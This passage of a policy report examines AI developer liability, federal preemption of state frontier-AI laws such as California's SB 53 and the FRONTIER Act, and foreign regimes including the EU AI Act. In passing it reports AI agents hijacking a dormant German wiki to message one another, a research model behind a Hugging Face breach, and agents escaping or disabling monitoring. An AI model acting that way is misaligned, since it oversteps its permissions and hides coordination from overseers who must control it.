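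A court or legislature could instead make the developer pay a third of every victim's losses. California's highest court did something similar in 1980, when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. The court let them recover damages from each major manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

Victims would also need the developer's records, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier companies' practices as often highly opaque. A law requiring developers to keep test results and agents' logs would help.

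### Models with public weights

Causation is even harder to prove when a model's weights are public, because there may be no logs to connect an attacker with the model. The developer can also blame whoever modified it.

Liability could still apply to the decision to publish a model's weights, since developers know that some users will remove safeguards. A careful developer could first test a version without safeguards and keep the weights private if it proved too dangerous. But researchers and small companies would then lose models they could study and adapt.

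The larger difficulty is that some publishers have few assets to lose. A nonprofit with $10 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe would expect to pay an average of $10,000 a year. A foreign company with no American assets might pay nothing. Requiring insurance before publication would help with the nonprofit if insurers sold such coverage, but only regulation or an agreement between governments is likely to influence the foreign company.

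### The pace of litigation

Garcia's son died in February 2024, and her case ended almost two years later without a trial. Large cases can take much longer. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008. A frontier developer might release dozens of models in that time.

But companies can respond long before a verdict. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. It also faced bad publicity and pressure from officials, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

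Liability deters less when payment is delayed. If a company values money at 10% a year, a $1 billion payment due in ten years costs it about $390 million today. Charging interest on damages from the date of the harm would correct for this. Courts can also order a company to stop dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, but a judge would need evidence of the danger by then.

### What would settle the matter

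Better evidence might resemble a study of insurance for underground fuel tanks. Michigan ended a public fund that had paid to clean up leaks, which left tank owners to buy private insurance priced according to risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White reported in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Insurers could judge a tank by its age and design, whereas they have little experience with frontier models. But if a state required AI insurance, researchers could similarly check whether developers with risk-based premiums had fewer serious incidents than those without.

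Weil's proposal also depends on whether precautions against ordinary accidents reduce catastrophic risk. Researchers could test this indirectly by measuring whether the fixes developers adopt after lawsuits over break-ins also make agents less likely to escape or disable monitoring. If escapes fell about as much as break-ins, the case for punitive damages would be much stronger. If only break-ins fell, then under Chen's model, regulation aimed directly at the extreme risk would be the better choice.

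For now, the evidence on preventing AI catastrophes is mostly theory and expert opinion. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists because the effectiveness of the measures was still uncertain. An appeals court ruling on whether a model is a product would clarify who can sue, but it would not make more money available to victims. A better sign that liability could deter or pay for a catastrophe would be an insurer offering a developer several billion dollars of cover, at a price that fell when the developer made its models safer.

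## Should federal law override state law?

California's SB 53 is in force and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, so a federal law on frontier AI would have to displace those statutes or work alongside them. Congress has argued about displacing state law, known as preemption, since 2025.

### The case for one national rulebook

A developer trains a model once and sells access to it in every state. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that companies want one standard for all fifty states. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of states where compliance is too hard. As an example, he cited some online safety laws that require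 companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

A state can also burden people who never voted for its legislators. If a California rule delayed a model by three months, Texans might have to wait too. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The federal government also has classified weapons knowledge that a state office would need to judge some catastrophic risks.

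### The case for letting states act

States have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. The federal bills support his point. Hendrix cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who think the developer rules in June's draft of the Great American AI Act draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

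State laws also provide a backup if federal officials do not enforce federal law. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objects that the June draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". They still disagree about whether states must stop regulating before a federal law has been shown to work, and whether states may later go further than that law.

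### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The sponsors did not need Democratic votes because budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money.

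After a compromise to cut the moratorium to five years collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of a decade-long moratorium. The vote is weaker evidence of how senators view preemption in general. Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had failed. The moratorium would also have suspended state laws without putting federal safety rules in their place, so a senator could oppose it and still want a national standard.

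Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). The final bill left it out.

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a broader compromise. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, describes her bill as an attempt to overcome resistance by combining preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech.

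### Order 14365 and the state laws it targets

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed a new Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose whatever remained of their money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme after they had paid for building networks.

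The president cannot override a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or violates the Constitution. One possible argument is that a state may not burden commerce in the rest of the country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

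MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the risk of losing broadband money still led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. They held back even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline to list the laws it considered onerous.

The first big test was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and so was not a frontier law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. No court had ruled by then, so nobody knows whether the federal government would have won. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according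 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Order 14365 had also called for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. On 1 July 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final policy statement would not bind a court, though a company could cite it when challenging a state law.

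### Pressure on Utah and Connecticut

The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required developers of popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use to have a plan to protect children. On 12 February a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

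HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill, so the letter may only have delayed it.

In Connecticut, the industry group CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. The administration and its allies can discourage some states from passing AI laws, but stopping all of them would take a federal statute.

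### The June draft's three-year bar

Under section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, evaluating it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate what happens at or after deployment, and the ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

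SB 53 includes duties on both sides of that line. A court would probably strike down the parts of its safety-framework duty that concern training and testing before release, but uphold the duties to publish a report when a model is released and to report incidents involving models already on the market. The quarterly summaries on internal use are harder to classify because Section 121 defines deployment as making a model "available for use" without specifying whether use by the developer's own staff counts.

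California's SB 243, which Center Forward (2026) describes as the state's companion-chatbot law, would mostly remain in force. It regulates products already in use, for example by requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A state law that told developers how to train a model to handle conversations about self-harm would be much more likely to be overridden, even if its purpose was to protect children.

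Negligence suits would still be possible, because the draft preserves "any remedy existing under the common law", the law that judges make case by case. A hospital hacked by an AI agent could, for example, argue that the developer had been careless. But a state could not enforce a special duty of care for training frontier models, such as the one in California's vetoed SB 1047.

The clause applies to every AI model, while the draft's federal safety duties apply only to frontier developers. States would therefore lose power over many models that Congress had not regulated. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states wrote in June that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Fiefia also objected to the clause's duration, telling the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

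### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the distinction between development and deployment. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, or reporting of safety incidents. The ban has no expiry date. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses that deploy AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI.

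This narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June clause, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the bill does not define "new", and SB 53's survival depends on that word. Suppose the president signs the bill on 1 July 2027:

- If "new" means adopted after that date, SB 53 survives in full and only later state laws fall.
- If it means additional to the federal duties, California could keep rules that match the federal ones but not stricter ones.
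- If Congress meant to clear states out of all three areas, SB 53's frameworks, model reports and incident reports all fall.

The sponsors seem to intend something close to the last reading. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the three existing state frontier laws as targets, and the bill forbids states to "enforce" such duties as well as adopt them. But the summary would not be part of the statute, and a judge could conclude that Congress included the word "new" deliberately.

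SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive on any reading, because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas. California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI also looks fairly safe, since it relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

A state chatbot law for minors would be safer from federal override than under the June draft. The exception for minors does not require states to avoid regulating developers, so it might even protect a rule about how developers train chatbots. On the sponsors' reading, if Utah had enacted HB 286, federal law would override its requirements for safety plans and incident reports but not for child-protection plans.

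Negligence suits would probably survive as general law, but the July bill omits the June draft's sentence about common-law remedies. The omission matters because section 9(b) bars any "other requirement" as well as laws and regulations. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a clause about state "law or regulation" did not cover common-law claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that "requirements" normally include common-law duties. If a hospital sued a developer for isolating an agent carelessly, there would be little risk that section 9(b) barred the claim. If the hospital claimed instead that the developer should have disclosed worrying test results, the developer could argue that section 9(b) did bar it. Congress could remove this doubt by restoring the June sentence.

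Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House, in its March 2026 framework, asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability. If Congress did so, someone harmed by a criminal's misuse of a model might have no state claim against the developer.

### Two gaps that section 9 would leave

Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whatever its size. If a company used 10^24 operations to train a model for designing viruses, the FRONTIER Act would impose no safety duties on the company, because the model is far below the federal threshold of 10^26. Yet section 9(b) could stop California from requiring the company to report a dangerous incident. California's legislature warned of such models when it passed SB 53. Congress could close this gap by preempting state law only for developers covered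 by the Act's duties.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules, because it sets no delay for preemption but would give developers up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, SB 53's framework duty could lapse that day and the federal one might not begin until 1 July 2028. A supporter of the bill quoted by Capitol Releases asked for state laws to stay in force until the federal duty begins, which would close the gap with almost no downside.

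### The November floor

Trahan's revised summary of 19 November would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no bill text has followed, so the proposal's effects depend on unpublished wording.

SB 53 shows how hard it could be to tell whether federal or state law is stricter. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the July bill gives them 72 hours and counts more events as incidents. The July bill is therefore stricter on reporting, but only SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

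The two laws also cover different companies. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years needs a safety framework under SB 53 but not under the July bill. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years needs a framework only under the July bill.

If a court compared whole laws, it might decide that SB 53 was weaker overall because it requires no audits, and displace all of it. California would then lose its whistleblower protections even though the federal act had none. If the court compared one provision at a time, California would keep those protections but lose the 15-day deadline. Congress should specify that courts compare provisions, which fits the purpose of a floor much better.

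Chatbot laws and negligence suits would presumably survive, as long as the new text keeps the exceptions in the July bill.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Rules on training and testing probably fall for three years; rules on released models probably survive | Disclosure and reporting duties fall on the sponsors' reading; whistleblower protections probably survive | Stricter provisions survive if courts compare one provision at a time |
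| Chatbot law for minors | Survives unless it regulates training | Survives | Probably survives |
| Negligence suit | Survives expressly | Probably survives, with some doubt over failure to disclose | Probably survives |

A federal floor, which states could exceed, would please many Democrats. Ted Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, would reject a bill that stopped states from going further, and is drafting his own testing and audit bill with a floor. But a floor gives industry less in return for accepting audits, because states could still add stricter rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and the administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". The floor may therefore make the bill harder to enact, although it improves the bill's treatment of state law.

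### What a patchwork would cost

The largest published figure in the debate comes from CCIA, whose chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity rather than an independent estimate.

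Those assumptions must include a large slowdown in AI adoption caused by state laws. Federal taxes usually take about 17% of national output. At that rate, $561 billion in extra revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output. If the economy grows by about 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, that would be almost 1% of everything the country produces over the decade.

The estimate also covers the preemption of state AI laws generally, not just those the FRONTIER Act would preempt. Many state AI laws regulate how people use AI, and section 9 of the Act would leave most of those in place. A frontier disclosure law does little to stop a hospital or a shop from adopting AI, so Congress can learn almost nothing from the $600 billion figure about what section 9 would save.

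CCIA's count of state bills has a similar weakness, because such totals can include very different measures. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. SB 53 can account for only one of those 131. Center Forward's list of bills Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 alone includes laws on labelling AI-generated content, deepfake pornography and pricing algorithms.

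Congress would need an estimate for frontier laws alone. An earlier example assumed that complying with one such law costs a large developer $2.5 million a year. The total then depends on how much the laws overlap:

| Frontier laws in force | Overlap with the first law | Yearly cost per developer | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | $3 million | 0.6% |
| 50 | 90% | $14.75 million | About 3% |
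| 50 | None | $125 million | 25% |

The current situation, with three state laws, is close to the first row. New York copied much of California's wording, so a developer can meet many of the duties in both states by following the stricter version. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which costs more but does not contradict the other two laws.

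The industry's better argument is that state laws could diverge in the future, even if they began with the same wording. New York's new office can write its own rules. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and some of those may pass their own frontier laws. The case for preemption would be much stronger if two states imposed duties that no developer could meet at the same time. But Congress could override those duties then, without barring every state from acting now.

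### Who would decide what is "more protective"

Judges would decide whether federal law overrode a state law, unless Congress gave that decision to someone else. A developer could sue to block a state law or argue in its defence that the law was invalid. Courts in California and New York might disagree, and a Supreme Court ruling could take years.

Federal medical-privacy rules show that a federal floor can work if it carefully defines which state laws are stricter. The rules preserve state laws that are "more stringent" and define that to include tighter limits on disclosing patients' records or greater rights for patients to see them. The test applies to individual provisions, not whole laws. A frontier AI act could similarly list shorter reporting deadlines, a wider definition of incidents, more independent audits and stronger whistleblower rights as more stringent. Some changes would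 still be hard to rank. For example, requiring developers to publish more about their safeguards might inform the public but also help an attacker.

Congress could instead let an official decide. Under federal trucking law, the transportation secretary decides whether a state safety rule is weaker or stricter than the federal one. The secretary can also block a stricter rule if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules or burdens interstate commerce unreasonably. In 2008 the department refused to use this power against California's rules on meal and rest breaks. In 2018, under a different president, it blocked those rules for many truck drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

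An official could tell developers whether federal law overrides a state provision faster and more consistently than the courts could. But the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would work for the commerce secretary, and the Commerce Department already has orders to list state AI laws it considers onerous. If Congress gave the decision to the Under Secretary, it should limit the question to whether the state provision protects people more than federal law does, leave the provision in force during the review, and let the state appeal.

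Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, suggested that Congress could avoid most of these comparisons by matching the strongest state protections in a federal law and leaving the rest to ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law overrides a state law only if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. California's 15-day deadline would stay in force alongside a 72-hour federal one, because a company could meet both. The company might have to file two reports, but SB 53 already lets California accept a federal report in place of its own. Butler's approach would still let states add duties, so companies that want one set of rules would probably reject it.

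### What would settle the dispute

From January 2027 developers will have to comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it will be possible to measure the cost of a second state law. Developers could give Congress's audit office records of the extra staff time that New York's rules require beyond California's. If the extra cost were about a tenth of the first law's cost, the evidence for a patchwork problem would be weak. If it were close to the first law's full cost, even laws with similar wording would be expensive to follow, and the case for a single rulebook would be stronger. The Congressional Budget Office could also estimate the effect of section 9 alone, using assumptions that both sides could check.

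To decide whether to trust federal enforcement, Congress would need more than better cost data. It could test that enforcement by starting with a federal floor and letting the Under Secretary propose replacing particular state rules after perhaps three years of federal audits and incident reports. Congress would then vote on each proposal. If the federal office had missed incidents that states caught, members would have good reason to keep the state rules.

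## What other national legislatures have chosen

The European Union and South Korea already have binding laws on frontier AI. Japan has passed a law without penalties, the United Kingdom has passed none, and China relies mostly on rules written by its ministries. The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, which makes it the closest equivalent to a federal statute, even though the EU is not a country. The Act is also the only one of these laws that allows very large fines against frontier developers.

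### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI, but a separate chapter covers providers of general-purpose models, including foreign companies that sell in Europe. These providers must all keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

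Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add a less heavily trained model with similar capabilities, as INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* explains. The threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, so the mixture-of-experts model described earlier, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the European rules but not California's. The Commission's power to add models avoids a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it.

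Under Article 55 of the Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

These duties are broad, and the Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, while one that does not must prove that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance" (statute reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

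As in California, signatories write a safety framework. They also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks when they release it, and they normally have to use independent outside evaluators. The Code defines "without undue delay" as a fixed period for each type of incident: two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day rule covers stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 53 covers them only if someone has been killed or injured.

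### What the Commission can do to a developer

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

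The European Commission has far broader powers to examine models than CAISI does. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand a model's weights, source code and all the access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they were testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

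How well the AI Office can use these powers depends on its staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the advocacy group Pour Demain called the projected staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

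### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

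OpenAI also filed an incident report about the dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. The agents had used the wiki to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

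On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

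In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that in November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step, so the Commission had probably not opened formal proceedings. By early December it had not announced a fine, a compulsory examination of a model or an order to withdraw one.

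In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the law's strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They urge EU leaders to build the capacity to check those declarations. Four months is too short a time to call the law a failure, since European competition cases against technology companies have often taken years. The Commission has at least obtained answers from companies that had no legal duty to answer similar questions from CAISI.

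### The gap for unreleased models

The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents that worry it most. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model it never released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, concludes that the reporting duty therefore did not clearly apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have made a similar argument about testing AI agents.

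The Commission can reply that Article 55, in the EU AI Act's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Development comes before release, so this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape.

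The reply works best for a model that the developer later sells, because the Commission can ask how the company managed risks while building it, but it works badly for a model that never leaves the company. American legislators have done better here, since SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover internal use. Congress could avoid the European dispute by having each duty start when training begins.

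### The United Kingdom's institute without a statute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers did not need a statute to create it, because a government department can hire scientists with its existing budget. The institute has more money and technical staff than CAISI, and developers have let it test important models before release. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart published joint results on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

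Britain's Conservative government preferred to leave AI rules to existing regulators. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models. Labour won the election, and in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those developers, but it did not name a bill.

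Ministers then postponed the legislation repeatedly. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they were reluctant to publish a bill that might put them at odds with the new Trump administration. A dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work also took up much of Parliament's time, and ministers began to discuss a broader bill covering both subjects. A government update on AI published on 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

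A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both chambers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, though its recommendations do not bind ministers. The committee examines whether government policy protects human rights, so it was concerned with more than catastrophic risk.

Britain's experience supports part of the case for public funding, but it also shows the limits of a testing body without legal powers. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking a voluntary commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had honoured its commitments. No British regulator had the power to settle the dispute or make Google publish anything sooner.

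### South Korea's threshold and Japan's law without penalties

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The law's implementing decree adds two conditions, on how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights.

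Under those conditions, the safety duties may not apply to any model. When the law took effect, officials said no existing model met the conditions, although Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The officials may have thought Grok 4 failed one of the other conditions, or they may not have accepted an outside estimate of a figure xAI had not published.

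The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer that neglected its safety duties only if the developer ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines could not come before January 2027. It said it would investigate during that period only in exceptional cases, such as a death. Even after the grace period, no large developer would change its plans to avoid a $20,000 fine, so the law depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

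Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act has no computing threshold and no fines. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance. In January 2026 the government asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. Such a request can work when a company values its reputation in Japan, or when the government could enforce it under privacy or obscenity laws, but it would do little to restrain a developer willing to ignore the government.

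### China's administrative rules

China has no general AI statute. The State Council, its cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI only in general terms. The detailed requirements come from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies, which can write rules far faster than a legislature. They published a draft of their main rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August that year.

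Under those rules, a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the Chinese public. In practice this works like a licence. An official technical standard from 2024 requires companies to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and reach a pass rate of at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Regulators had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024, and local officials had penalised some unregistered services.

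Many of the test questions concern politics, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass and still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. China's experience therefore shows that a government can make many companies get permission before release, but it gives little evidence about whether officials can judge catastrophic risk.

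| Instrument | Computing threshold | Regulator | Maximum penalty | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations, or designation | European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Information requests, 24 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom: no frontier statute | None | None; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | None | None |
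| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | No fines before January 2027 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | Strategy headquarters led by the prime minister | None | No penalties to enforce |
| China's generative AI rules | None | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws | Local penalties by 2024 |

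### Whether binding rules drive developers away

A company cannot escape the AI Act by moving its offices, because the Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market. American opponents of regulation often warn that developers will leave, but to avoid the Act a developer would have to stop selling to a market of about 450 million people, and no leading American developer has done so. Meta refused to sign the Code but still offers AI products in Europe. Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Code and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began.

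Mistral's chief executive had joined dozens of other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The EU later granted part of this request by postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Industry pressure can therefore weaken or delay a law after it passes, even if companies never carry out a threat to leave.

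South Korea provides little evidence about whether AI laws keep companies away. OpenAI opened a Seoul office in September 2025, after the AI Basic Act passed, but the act's $20,000 fine is too small to deter a company.

### Whether binding rules delay releases

Europeans have certainly waited for some AI products:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, about four months after its first release, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
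- Anthropic opened its Claude website and app to Europeans in May 2024, ten months after Americans and Britons could use the website.
- Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with regulators was over training on users' personal data.
- OpenAI released its Sora video generator in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU or the UK until 28 February 2025, 81 days later.

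All of these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Companies might have been preparing for the Act, but where they or regulators gave a reason, privacy law is a more likely cause. Sora's delay in the UK, which had no frontier AI law, also suggests something other than the AI Act was responsible. OpenAI released GPT-5 to Europeans and Americans at the same time on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began.

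Strict rules can still reduce what reaches the market. In a 2022 working paper, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues compared apps in Google's store before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. They reported that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and that launches of new apps fell by half. Many of those apps came from small developers that could not easily afford to comply, whereas the EU's systemic-risk duties fall mainly on a few rich companies. The findings are therefore more relevant to rules that cover every AI developer than to rules with a high threshold.

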